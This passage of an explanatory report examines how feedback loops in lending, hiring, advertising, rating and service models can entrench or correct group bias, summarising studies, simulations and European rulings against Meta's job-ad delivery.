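The lender in the first example stayed stuck at 60 per cent, but the most biased model recovered because it still trusted about one woman in a hundred. Each round had roughly 30 women among the second players, so the model got a new example about once every three rounds. Most of the women it trusted reciprocated, which raised its predictions for women like them. It then trusted more women and gathered evidence faster.

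The design made the model's task easier because the records of what people did were accurate and the same 256 people kept coming back. The researchers accept that by the later rounds the model was probably memorising individuals to some extent, whereas a lender mostly meets new applicants. The result shows that updating can undo a bias when a little evidence gets through, but it gives almost no indication of how long that would take at a bank.

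### Overrides that produce biased data

The system's choice was final in that game, but in many organisations a loan officer or recruiter can override the model, which changes which outcomes the organisation records. Bauer, Heigl and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops in Machine Learning*, studied this effect by using existing data on real behaviour to simulate an investment game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who then decides how much to give back. The model makes a prediction, a decision follows, and the outcome can be used in the next update only if the decision was to trust.

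As in the earlier study, updating the model reduced discrimination over time and made the exchanges more efficient. People with the power to override the model could stop this correction or make an initially unbiased model discriminatory. *Algorithmic Discrimination*, from SAFE, the Frankfurt finance institute behind both studies, concludes that retraining helps "only if the human in the loop does not perpetuate discriminatory behaviors".

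A loan officer's override could prevent a lending model from correcting an error. Suppose the model underestimates how likely people in group B are to repay, but still recommends a few of them for loans. If they received the loans and repaid them, the model's estimate for the group would rise. If an officer who distrusts group B turns them down, there are no repayments to record and the estimate stays the same.

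A model can stay accurate even if a loan officer refuses some of the applicants it recommends. If it correctly estimates that 80 per cent of loans to group B would succeed, and the officer refuses 15 out of every 100 people in B at random, 80 per cent of the loans actually made to B will still succeed. A provider that trains only on those loans has slightly less data, but the estimate stays correct. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes a common shortcut in hiring software, counting everyone who did not get an interview as a failure. If the lender treated refused applicants the same way, group B's record would show 85 × 0.8 = 68 successes per 100 applicants. That is below the cut-off, so after one update the model would recommend refusing the whole group. This would happen whenever an officer refused more than one in eight people in B, and the new model would then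 appear to confirm the officer's opinion.

A harsh officer can also bias the data the opposite way. If the officer approves only the strongest applicants from group B, the loans to B will perform unusually well, and the model may become too optimistic about the group's other applicants. An officer who overrides refusals and lends to people in B supplies evidence that the model lacks. An auditor can therefore learn little from the override rate without also knowing the direction of the overrides and how the provider codes them.

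The 2024 simulation shows that human overrides can stop a correction from working, so adding a human decision-maker is not always a safeguard. It does not show how often this happens in banks, which depends on how often real loan officers override, whom they override against and what the bank records afterwards. The Colombian police captains who rejected corrected crime forecasts give some reason to take the risk seriously, but they were also taking part in an experiment.

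An organisation that trains its model on human judgements may not notice that the model is getting worse. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) gives the example of a company that updates a medical model on doctors' diagnoses and then rates the model by how well it matches them. Unless the company pays to find out what patients really had, it can't tell whether the model is getting better or worse with each update.

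### Lending in order to learn

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means accepting some applicants whom the model would refuse and seeing how they turn out. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Kilbertus and others that decisions must be partly random to avoid making bias worse. The simplest method is a lottery that accepts, say, one in fifty of the applicants below the cut-off.

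A more economical method is to explore where the model knows least. An upper confidence bound algorithm ranks people by the most optimistic estimate that the data still reasonably allow:

score = estimate + 1.96 × uncertainty.

In the lending example, a simple measure of uncertainty is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the estimated repayment rate and n is the number of past loans used to estimate it. If the estimate of 60 per cent for B comes from 20 loans, the uncertainty is about 11 points and the score is about 81 per cent. That is above the cut-off, so the lender starts lending to B.

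If B really does repay at 60 per cent, as the model estimated, the score drops below 70 once the lender has data on about 93 loans, 73 of them new. About 29 of the new loans would default. A lender that breaks even at a repayment rate of 70 per cent could have absorbed 22 defaults, so its loss is equivalent to about seven defaults beyond break-even. If B instead repays at 80 per cent, the estimate will have risen to about 76 per cent after the same number of loans, and B qualifies without any bonus. The lender risks a limited loss to avoid an exclusion that could be permanent. These figures leave out chance variation, and a real lender would have to run the same test for many types of applicant at once.

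### A test on job applications

Li and colleagues tried this on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in business and data analytics. The company's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs, and only one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers built two models that predicted whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They trained both on applications from 2016 and 2017, used them to choose interviewees from January 2018 to April 2019, and updated them after every 100 applicants.

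The first model picked the applicants with the best predictions. The second added an exploration bonus, which was larger for applicants whose education, work history and other features were unusual in the training data. Both picked as many applicants as the recruiters had.

| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, 2018–19 | 13% | 34% | not known |
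| Recruiters' choices | 9% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary updating model | 4% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploration model | 24% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The ordinary model found people the company wanted to hire about three times as often as the recruiters did, but it more than halved the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants. The model that explored more than doubled that share. Its estimated hiring rate was about five percentage points lower than the ordinary model's, but by the end of the period the two rates were practically the same.

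Those hiring rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred their prospects from similar applicants whom the recruiters did interview. This method would overrate the models if recruiters could spot weaknesses that weren't in the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could test for this. If recruiters could spot such weaknesses, the few people chosen by strict recruiters should have done better than the many chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

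Lenient recruiters also provide a kind of unplanned exploration, because they interview borderline people whom a strict colleague would have turned away. Of these interviewees, the company hired 8.5 per cent of those whom the ordinary model scored in the upper half and 5.6 per cent of those in the lower half. But only 4.5 per cent of the upper half were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9 per cent of the lower half. Under the exploration model, 9.8 per cent of the upper half and 6.9 per cent of the lower half were Black or Hispanic, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

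The test provides much weaker evidence about feedback. The models could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If the exploration model picked 50 theatre graduates and the company had interviewed five of them, the model got only five outcomes. Its estimates stayed uncertain for longer and it went on giving such applicants a bonus, so a live system might not have kept the Black and Hispanic share as high as 24 per cent. Li and colleagues saw no sign of either model learning during the 16 months. The ordinary model's low share of Black and Hispanic interviewees is a difference between two selection methods, and the study does not show that this difference grew with each update.

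To test how the models learn, the researchers altered the data so that Black applicants got steadily better until the company would have hired every one of them. The exploration model quickly shifted to choosing Black applicants almost exclusively. The ordinary model made the same shift much more slowly because it had selected so few Black applicants for interviews at first. When the researchers made a minority group's prospects decline instead, the exploration model sharply cut the number it chose. Exploration therefore helps a model learn about applicants, but it doesn't guarantee any group a share of the places.

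A quota guarantees minority candidates a share of those selected, but when the researchers made the ordinary model's selections match the racial mix of the applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 per cent, no better than the recruiters'. They say this is because a quota applied to every 100 applicants forces the company to take minority candidates at a fixed pace, whether or not strong ones are applying at the time.

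### The objection to experimenting on applicants

People who apply for a loan or a job have not volunteered for a study. The more acceptance could harm them, the more this matters. An exploratory interview takes up an applicant's afternoon and, when slots are limited, a place that would have gone to someone the model rated higher. An exploratory loan can leave a borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. A lender that knowingly lends to people who will probably default, in order to improve its data, puts part of the burden of its research on them. In bail decisions, the people at risk include potential victims, who had no part in the decision.

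A good reply is that refusing people on thin evidence also harms them without their consent. This is most convincing for applicants whose predictions are uncertain. It does not justify lending to someone whose poor prospects are well established. Selecting applicants by an upper confidence bound avoids most such loans, but a plain lottery does not. Lenders can limit the harm further by starting with small loans and exploring only just below the cut-off, though they will then learn more slowly about applicants who score far below it.

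Exploration can also raise a legal problem if race or sex counts towards the bonus, because the system then treats people differently based on a protected trait. Li and colleagues therefore ran a version without race, ethnicity or gender. Black and Hispanic applicants' share of interviews fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' 9 per cent, and the estimated hiring rate dropped slightly. Many interview places also moved from white to Asian applicants, who were no longer disadvantaged for belonging to the largest group in the data.

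A lender that won't experiment can still avoid treating its accepted applicants as typical of all applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, by Valdrighi and colleagues, proposes assigning each refused applicant a range of plausible repayment probabilities and training the model to do well even in the worst case within that range. The paper proves a limit on how much one such update can differ from an update made with complete data. For a standard scoring model, the limit is proportional to the average width of the ranges, with accepted applicants counted as having zero width. In a lending simulation, the method produced results close to those of training with every outcome. But a lender that knows nothing about the people it refuses must use a range from 0 to 100 per cent, which makes the limit very loose. Narrowing the range requires evidence, such as loans the lender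 made under an earlier, more generous policy.

### When updating narrows a disparity

Updating a model can correct an unfairly low estimate only if the organisation accepts some people of the type it used to refuse, its staff don't use overrides to keep them out, and it accurately records how they perform. Exploration, which means accepting some of these people to learn how they perform, doesn't ensure that the records are accurate.

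Hiring is the harder case. Li and colleagues measured applicants' quality by whether the company hired them after an interview, because only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had job performance ratings. If interviewers mark down Black candidates, interviewing more of them produces more records of apparent failure, and an exploration algorithm will learn the interviewers' prejudice faster than an ordinary algorithm would. Performance ratings may not solve this, because the managers who write them may be prejudiced too.

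Lenders also influence repayment, although it looks more objective. If a bank grants payment holidays more readily to customers in group A, some borrowers in group B will default who would have recovered with the same help. In the lending example, B's recorded repayment rate falls below the cut-off once only slightly more than one in eight of its good borrowers are recorded as defaulters. The lender would then refuse people from B, even though it had previously accepted them, watched them carefully and updated its model on real outcomes.

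## Advertising, ranking and rating systems that learn from user responses

Online platforms mostly lack an outcome as firm as loan repayment is for a bank. They show people adverts, tradespeople, job candidates or films, and count users' clicks, purchases or star ratings as signs of success or failure. Users therefore produce the training data, and their prejudices can enter it.

### How a click becomes a training signal

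When Facebook has an advert slot to fill for a user, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination through optimization* that Facebook ranks the adverts by "total value", so the highest bid doesn't always win. Total value combines the bid, an estimate of how likely people are to act on the advert, and a score for its quality and its relevance to the user. Platforms base such estimates on records of how users responded to earlier adverts.

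In a simplified version, an employer bids $1 per click for an advert seeking mechanics, and the system estimates that 2 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women would click. Showing the advert is then worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If rival adverts are worth 1.5 cents, the mechanic advert wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. A twofold difference in estimated click rates therefore means that no women see the advert. Like the lender that refuses a whole group, the system then gets no data from the excluded group that could correct its estimate.

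This can happen without a protected trait in the data. Suppose a platform ranks plumbers using only an account number and a count of clicks. Customers see names and photographs, and some avoid plumbers with foreign-sounding names. Those plumbers get fewer clicks and drop down the list. The platform can't fix this by deleting ethnicity from its data, because it never recorded ethnicity.

Users can also make a system prejudiced on purpose. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from conversations with the public. Some users sent it abusive messages to influence what it learned, Tay began posting racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Sabotage like this is easy to notice, unlike a slight preference spread over millions of ordinary clicks.

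### Two plumbers on one list

Suppose two equally good plumbers, A and B, appear on the same results page. Out of every 100 customers, 9 click the plumber listed first and 3 click the one listed second, whoever that is, because many people never look past the first listing. For the first few days the platform lists them in random order, and by luck A gets 6 clicks and B gets 5. The platform then starts sorting by total clicks.

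| Searches since sorting began | A's clicks | B's clicks | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | 55% |
| 100 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 96 | 35 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 906 | 305 | 75% |

These are average results if A stays on top, as it probably will. Each new click has a three-in-four chance of going to A, so B has a one-in-three chance of ever drawing level. Once A is seven clicks ahead, which takes about 100 searches, B's chance is roughly one in 2,200. An analyst looking at the final counts would conclude that customers prefer A by three to one, although they have no preference.

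Luck alone makes this unfair to individuals but not to groups. If A and B come from different ethnic groups, each group will end up ahead about equally often over thousands of such pairs. A group disparity arises only if something makes the early clicks favor the same group each time.

Now suppose customers are 10 per cent less likely to click B's listing because of B's name, so B gets 8.1 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 2.7 in second. The table shows the long-run clicks per 100 searches, averaged over many such pairs.

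| How the platform orders the list | A's clicks | B's clicks | B's clicks as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.0 | 5.4 | 90% |
| By total clicks, from the first day | 6.3 | 5.1 | 81% |
| By total clicks, after 10,000 searches in random order | 8.8 | 2.9 | 33% |

Sorting from the first day only roughly doubles the effect of the prejudice, because early luck still decides most cases and A ranks above B in only 55 per cent of pairs. If a platform collects plenty of data before it starts sorting, luck matters much less. A then ranks higher in about 96 per cent of pairs, and a 10 per cent disadvantage becomes a 67 per cent one. More data makes the outcome worse for B's group because the prejudice shows up more reliably in the data.

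### Random positions and corrected counts

If the platform keeps the order random, each plumber spends half the time in first place. Without prejudice, A's 6–5 lead becomes a negligible 66–65, on average, after 1,000 searches, whereas with prejudice the gap stays at 10 per cent. Random order is worse for customers when one plumber really is better, because they have to look further down the list to find that person.

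A cheaper option is to correct the counts. First place attracts three times as many clicks as second, so the platform counts each click on the second listing as three. In the example without prejudice, 1,000 searches bring A 90 new clicks and B 30, which count as 90, so the false preference for A disappears. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. It resembles giving less weight to crime records from heavily patrolled areas.

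The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how much position affects clicks. If the platform estimates that first place attracts only twice as many clicks, B's 30 clicks count as 60 and B still looks a third worse than A. The most reliable way to measure the effect is to swap the order in a small random share of searches, which is a form of exploration.

Correcting for position doesn't remove customers' prejudice. With the 10 per cent preference, the corrected counts after 1,000 searches are 90 for A and 81 for B. These counts accurately measure what customers do, and the percentage gap between them doesn't grow. But a platform that sorts by them will always put A first, so B gets only 30 per cent as many clicks as A, slightly worse for B than sorting by uncorrected clicks. Ranking turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in exposure, even when the scores are accurate.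 To avoid that, the platform would have to share the top position between A and B, or hide names and photographs until after the customer has clicked.

### A simulated recommender's blind spot

In *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020) simulated a recommender that learns one user's taste. The invented items formed two well-separated clusters, one the user liked and one the user disliked. In each of 200 rounds, the system showed an item, the user labelled it, and the model updated. The researchers compared three ways of choosing the item and ran the whole process 40 times.

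When the system chose items at random, or those for which its predictions were least certain, its dividing line between liked and disliked items converged on the true one. When it chose the items the user would most probably like, as a commercial recommender does, it classified fewer and fewer items as relevant. As in lending, the loop corrected overestimates but not underestimates. The line moved more when the user responded more often, and did not shift significantly when the user labelled only 1 per cent of the items shown.

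The blind spot is the set of relevant items that the model scores below 0.5, which the user may therefore never see. In the invented data, it grew from about 7 of the 200 relevant test items, or 3.5 per cent, to 4 per cent, so the loop itself seems to have added little. In a similar simulation using real film ratings, the blind spot reached 75 per cent. That model predicted a user's taste from film genres alone, so weak predictions probably account for part of the figure.

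The simulation follows items, not groups of people. It would describe discrimination only if the items were workers or job candidates and the model grouped them by something related to a protected trait. Its most useful result for an auditor is the comparison between selection rules, because the same model learned the right or wrong boundary depending on which items it showed.

### Adverts that mention arrest

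The hypothesis that an advert system could learn racial prejudice from clicks owes much to *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013). A search for the name of Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, had produced an advert headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?", although the advertiser, the records seller Instant Checkmate, held no arrest record under that name. Sweeney then searched for 2,184 full names of real people on Google.com and on Reuters.com, which carried adverts supplied by Google. The first names were ones given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies.

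On Reuters, a Black-identifying name was 25 per cent more likely than a white-identifying one to get an advert suggesting an arrest, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Some individual names show larger gaps but are less representative. The word "arrest" appeared in over 80 per cent of the company's adverts for DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine, and in under 30 per cent of those for Geoffrey, Jill and Emma. But it also appeared in 81 per cent of those for Dustin, a mainly white name, and in only 25 per cent of those for Imani, a mainly Black one.

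Google let an advertiser supply several versions of an advert's text for the same search. It began by showing each version equally often, then shifted towards the one that attracted the most clicks. If readers were more inclined to click "Arrested?" beside a Black-sounding name, the system would show that version more often for such names, even if nobody at Google or the advertiser, Instant Checkmate, intended this. Instant Checkmate's founders said that they had supplied the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. Sweeney offered learning from clicks as one possible explanation, alongside skewed texts from Instant Checkmate and the way Google stored adverts for quick delivery.

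The click explanation fits the results on Google.com less well. Of the company's 432 adverts there, 90 per cent mentioned arrest, so the two groups differed mainly in whether an advert appeared at all. Sweeney's counts give 366 adverts for 835 Black-identifying names and 66 for 1,349 white-identifying names. A choice between versions of a text cannot explain that difference, but the company's bids or Google's rules for showing any advert might. To test the click explanation, a researcher would have to follow a new advert from its first day and check whether its versions appeared equally often at first and later at rates that differed by race.

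### Job adverts with neutral targeting

Ali and colleagues ran hundreds of their own adverts on Facebook, spending over $8,500. In each test of advert content, they ran the adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so competition from other advertisers affected each advert equally. Facebook reports the gender of an advert's audience but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another. A viewer's region then indicated their race.

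The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job, using five images for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white for lumber jobs, 85 per cent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 per cent Black for taxi jobs. Audiences for housing adverts also varied, from 51 per cent Black to over 72 per cent Black.

Part of the skew in Facebook's advert delivery comes from prices. When researchers ran the same advert with different daily budgets, the audience was over 55 per cent male at the lowest budgets and under 45 per cent male at the highest. This supports an earlier study's explanation for why adverts for careers in science and technology reached more men, although women were more likely to click on them. Other advertisers appear to bid more to reach women, so adverts with low budgets lose those auctions. If so, clicks alone would have favoured women,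 but competition from other advertisers outweighed that effect.

The rest depends on the advert's content, especially its picture. To find out whether Facebook was reacting to users' responses or to the picture, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine images almost transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. The invisible pictures reached men and women in much the same proportions as the visible ones. In another test, the researchers swapped the images on a bodybuilding advert and a cosmetics advert after six and a half hours. Within an hour the two audiences had also swapped, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

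The skew was therefore present from the start and did not come from clicks on those particular adverts. This is strong evidence that delivery was skewed, but not that the skew grows as users respond. Feedback may still have contributed earlier, when Facebook's models learned from past adverts which pictures men and women tend to click, but an outsider who buys adverts for a day cannot see that history.

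Facebook could reply that it was matching people to jobs they were qualified for, which US law permits. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) designed a test to rule out this explanation in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They ran pairs of adverts for jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differ by sex. For example, 98 per cent of drivers for the pizza chain Domino's are men, while more than half of drivers for the grocery service Instacart are women. If qualifications explained the skew, both adverts should reach the same mix of men and women.

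On Facebook, the paired adverts reached different mixes of men and women. The Domino's advert went to a larger share of men, the software job at Netflix reached more women than the one at Nvidia, and a sales job at a jeweller reached more women than one at a car dealer. The differences were statistically significant in all nine comparisons, three for each kind of job. The pattern suggests that the system had learned to associate employers with gender. Past responses are an obvious possible source of these associations, but the experiment did not trace where they came from.

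The researchers ran the same pairs of adverts on LinkedIn and found a significant difference in only one of nine comparisons, and that was barely over the threshold. This is limited evidence of even delivery. LinkedIn doesn't report gender, so the researchers inferred it from location, and in one set of runs they could do this for only about 300 to 500 views per advert. Women made up 49 per cent of those views for Domino's and 54 per cent for Instacart. A test of that size would usually miss a real difference of five points. On the other hand, the jeweller's advert in the same set reached a smaller share of women than the car dealer's, which goes against the stereotype and suggests that both gaps were due to chance.

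The adverts so far used an objective called "conversion", which asks the platform to find people likely to act. When Imana and colleagues instead asked Facebook to show the adverts to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each kind of job remained significant. Optimising for responses therefore seems to add to the skew without being its only source. Employers who choose conversion, the ordinary setting for attracting applicants, may therefore make their own recruitment more skewed.

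### Two equality bodies rule on Facebook

In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness placed real job adverts on Facebook in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9 per cent of the adverts for typically male jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6 per cent of those for typically female jobs such as preschool teacher.

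On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated against users on the basis of gender. The Institute found that the experiments created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, by Dotto for CNN, reports that Meta acknowledged gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The ruling is not binding, but a court hearing the case would have to consider it.

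The skew in the experiments arose after the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience, so Meta's standing defence, that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender, does not address it. Ali and colleagues point out that restrictions on targeting push advertisers towards larger audiences, which give the delivery algorithm more room to select who sees the advert.

The Dutch ruling also deals with feedback. Because the algorithm learns from clicks, it can build up a stereotyped picture of users and reinforce it if nobody checks. According to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute therefore found that Meta has a duty to monitor how much stereotyping occurs and to take measures to neutralise it. Because this reasoning concerns a risk, the Institute did not need to find that the skew had grown, and Global Witness's figures do not show that it did.

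France's Defender of Rights reached the same conclusion about indirect discrimination on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to put measures in place, according to HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. Meta rejected the decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In the United States, Meta had already agreed, in a settlement with the Justice Department, to change how it delivers housing adverts.

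### Customers' ratings of workers

Platforms for home repairs, deliveries and other short jobs ask customers to rate the worker, and the rating influences who gets the next job. The best recent evidence on race comes from *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality* (Botelho, Jun and colleagues, 2025), which compared workers' ratings and incomes before and after a home-services platform replaced its five-star scale with a choice between thumbs up and thumbs down.

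Under the old scale, non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, in a dataset of nearly 70,000 ratings. *How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*, in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, reports that the lower ratings reduced non-white workers' earnings to 91 cents for every dollar that white workers earned. A gap of 0.07 stars would arise if 7 in every 100 customers gave a non-white worker four stars for work that would have earned a white worker five. When almost everyone's average is close to five, even a gap this small can determine who ranks above whom, just as a few clicks did for the plumbers.

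Yale Alumni Magazine reports that the racial difference disappeared after the switch from five stars to thumbs up or down. The researchers' explanation is that a customer with a vague reservation can take off one star, often without realising why. With only two options, the customer has to decide whether the work was good or bad, and a mild prejudice is rarely enough to make them rate good work as bad.

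Two rating options carry less information than five, so excellent workers lose the chance to stand out. On this platform they lost little, because 85 per cent of customers were already giving five stars, as Murray notes in an article for Rice University. The loss would be larger where customers use the whole scale.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if something else changed at the same time. But white and non-white workers went through the switch together, so any other explanation would have to involve something that helped only non-white workers. Ravanera points out in a research brief on the study that it is not yet known whether the same change would work against discrimination by gender, age or disability, or in ordinary workplaces.

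The study measures how customers' prejudice lowers workers' ratings and how lower ratings reduce their income, which is a necessary step in any rating loop. It doesn't show that the gap was widening before the switch. To show that, researchers would have to follow workers from their first job and see whether those with slightly lower early ratings got fewer bookings, and so fewer chances to recover. They would also have to include workers who quit, because dropping them would make the gap look smaller than it was.

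Unlike correcting the ranking afterwards, switching to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down scale requires no data on anyone's race. But customers can still avoid non-white workers when choosing whom to book, and mild prejudice becomes harder to measure. A platform that makes the switch should therefore keep comparing bookings and earnings between groups, and not treat equal ratings as proof of equal treatment.

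## People who leave, give up or are changed by decisions

In policing, lending and advertising, feedback works mainly by leaving the system with false or incomplete records of people. Decisions can also change the people themselves. Users abandon a service that keeps failing them, a loan or a jail term alters someone's prospects, and workers who expect rejection stop preparing for the job. Better records would not remove the resulting disparity, because it reflects real changes in people's behaviour or circumstances.

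### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that loses the users it serves badly. In each round, every group changes size by the same rule:

next round's users = present users × share who stay + newcomers.

As a group's average loss (the penalty for a model's errors) rises, a smaller share of its members stay. The provider then retrains the model on the remaining users. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all users, so a group that has shrunk counts for less.

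In this invented example, a voice assistant has 8,000 native speakers and 2,000 non-native speakers as users. It gets 5 per cent of the native speakers' requests wrong and 20 per cent of the non-native speakers'. Each month the share of a group that quits equals its error rate, so 400 people leave each group. Another 400 join each, so the numbers hold steady. Then an outage drives away 200 non-native speakers. The model now has fewer of their recordings to learn from, and its error rate for them rises. The table compares two models. In one, which depends heavily on these recordings, every 100 missing users add 2 percentage points of error. In the other, they add half a point. For simplicity, nothing changes for native speakers.

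| | Non-native users (2 points) | Error rate (2 points) | Non-native users (half a point) | Error rate (half a point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of round 1 | 1,800 | 24.0% | 1,800 | 21.0% |
| Start of round 2 | 1,768 | 24.6% | 1,822 | 20.9% |
| Start of round 3 | 1,732 | 25.4% | 1,841 | 20.8% |
| After round 3 | 1,693 | 26.1% | 1,859 | 20.7% |

When the group is 100 users short of 2,000, about 20 fewer people quit each month while 400 still join, which pulls the group back towards 2,000. But each extra percentage point of error drives out about 20 more people a month. The group therefore recovers if losing 100 users raises its error rate by less than one point, and shrinks further if the rise is larger. In the 2-point version, the group stops shrinking at 1,000 users and a 40 per cent error rate, when 400 people again leave and 400 join each month. By then the overall error rate, which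 providers usually watch, has risen only from 8 to 8.9 per cent.

Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition of the same kind for groups that start out equal in size and in loss. That fair arrangement is unstable if

S > K × (1 − r) / d.

K is the number of groups, r is the share of users who stay, and d is how fast that share falls as loss rises. S measures how strongly a change in the mix of users alters the groups' losses after retraining. In the paper's simplest example, one group wants −1, the other wants 1, and the service has to offer everyone the same number. Loss is the squared distance between the number offered and the number a user wants, and r is e^(−loss). At the fair midpoint of 0, S is 4 and the right-hand side is about 3.4, so a small imbalance grows by about 10 per cent a round. The only other equilibria give one group exactly what it wants.

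### Training for the worst-served users

A voice assistant's provider often doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it can't directly train the model to reduce the loss of the worst-served group. Hashimoto and colleagues instead use distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss that any moderate re-weighting of the data could produce. If the provider can name a minimum size for the smallest group, say 10 per cent of users, it can allow enough re-weighting to cover every group at least that large.

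The method ignores every example whose loss is below a cut-off. For the rest, it squares the amount by which the loss exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, losses of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.01 and 0.16. Improving further on users the model already serves well therefore does not reduce the total. In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training became unstable, and on most runs the accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept it at about 80 per cent.

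The researchers also tested the method on people. They trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English, with different mixes of the two. Each of 1,000 online workers then retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with a system's help and said whether they would keep using it. Robust training raised the share who said they would keep using it from 70 to 85 per cent for African-American English and lowered it slightly for Standard American English.

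This is evidence that the training method affects satisfaction, but weaker evidence that it affects whether people leave. The workers were copying a dialect the researchers had assigned to them, which may not have been their own, and they had nothing to lose by saying they would keep using a free tool. The researchers also didn't observe anyone leaving. They simulated the later rounds from the survey answers because a live experiment would have been too expensive.

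They also call the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions. The badly served people it finds may not belong to a protected group, and a saboteur's false data can look like a minority with high losses. If non-native speakers quit because of errors, a rule that equalises something other than errors between the groups will not keep them.

### Loans that raise or lower a credit score

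A refused borrower misses the chance to build a credit history, but an accepted one can also end up worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) assumes that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. A bank is usually more cautious. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, for example, it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80 per cent.

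The outcome curve plots a group's average change in score against the share of the group that gets loans, with loans going to the safest borrowers first. Here is one for an invented group of five equal bands.

| Share of the group given loans | Chance of repayment in the last band added | Average score change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% | 55% | +6.8 |
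| 80% | 40% | −5.3 |
| 100% | 20% | −26.3 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to the top band. A rule might require it to lend to this group at the same rate as to a richer one. A common rate of 40 per cent helps the group, but above about 46 per cent the group does worse than it would have without the rule. At about 71 per cent its average score doesn't change, and above that the loans lower it. The danger is greatest for a small group, because the bank will choose a common rate that suits its larger group of customers.

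Liu and colleagues ran the same calculation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Lending to the same share of each group lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned. Lending to the same share of creditworthy people in each group did not lower it in either case. However, the researchers prove that for some distributions of scores, this second rule makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit.

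A profit-seeking bank in this model never lowers a group's average score, but only because it is stricter than the borrowers' interest requires. In the table it stops at 20 per cent when 40 would be better for the group, so the result does not justify leaving banks alone. The model also assumes that the bank knows everyone's true chance of repayment. If a bank underestimates a group's chances, as a lender with selective labels may do indefinitely, it lends too little to start with, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

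The scores in the calculation are real, but the 75-point gains and 150-point losses are assumptions, and the model covers a single round in which refusal doesn't change anyone's score. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead maximise the disadvantaged group's average score without giving up more than a fixed amount of profit. That would give the 40 per cent rate in the table, provided the bank could reliably predict how a loan would affect each borrower.

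### Low expectations that come true

People also respond to decisions they expect. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) showed how two groups with identical abilities can end up with different skills because employers expect their skills to differ. The following example applies their reasoning to invented numbers.

Workers decide whether to train for a better job. Their training costs are spread evenly from almost nothing to $10,000, and promotion is worth $10,000 to every worker. Employers can't see who has trained, so they use a test. Trained workers pass 40 per cent of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Untrained workers get an unclear result 20 per cent of the time and otherwise fail. A bad promotion costs an employer three times what a good one earns, so employers promote only people who are at least 75 per cent likely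 to have trained.

Suppose employers expect 80 per cent of group A to train. A worker from group A with an unclear result is 92 per cent likely to have trained, and gets the promotion. Training raises the worker's chance of promotion from 20 to 100 per cent. That increase is worth $8,000, so 80 per cent of the group train.

Employers expect only 40 per cent of group B to train. For a B worker, the same unclear test result means a 67 per cent chance of having trained, which is too low for promotion, so employers promote only those who pass. Training raises a B worker's chance of promotion from 0 to 40 per cent, which is worth $4,000, and 40 per cent of them train, so employers' expectations are correct for this group as well as the other.

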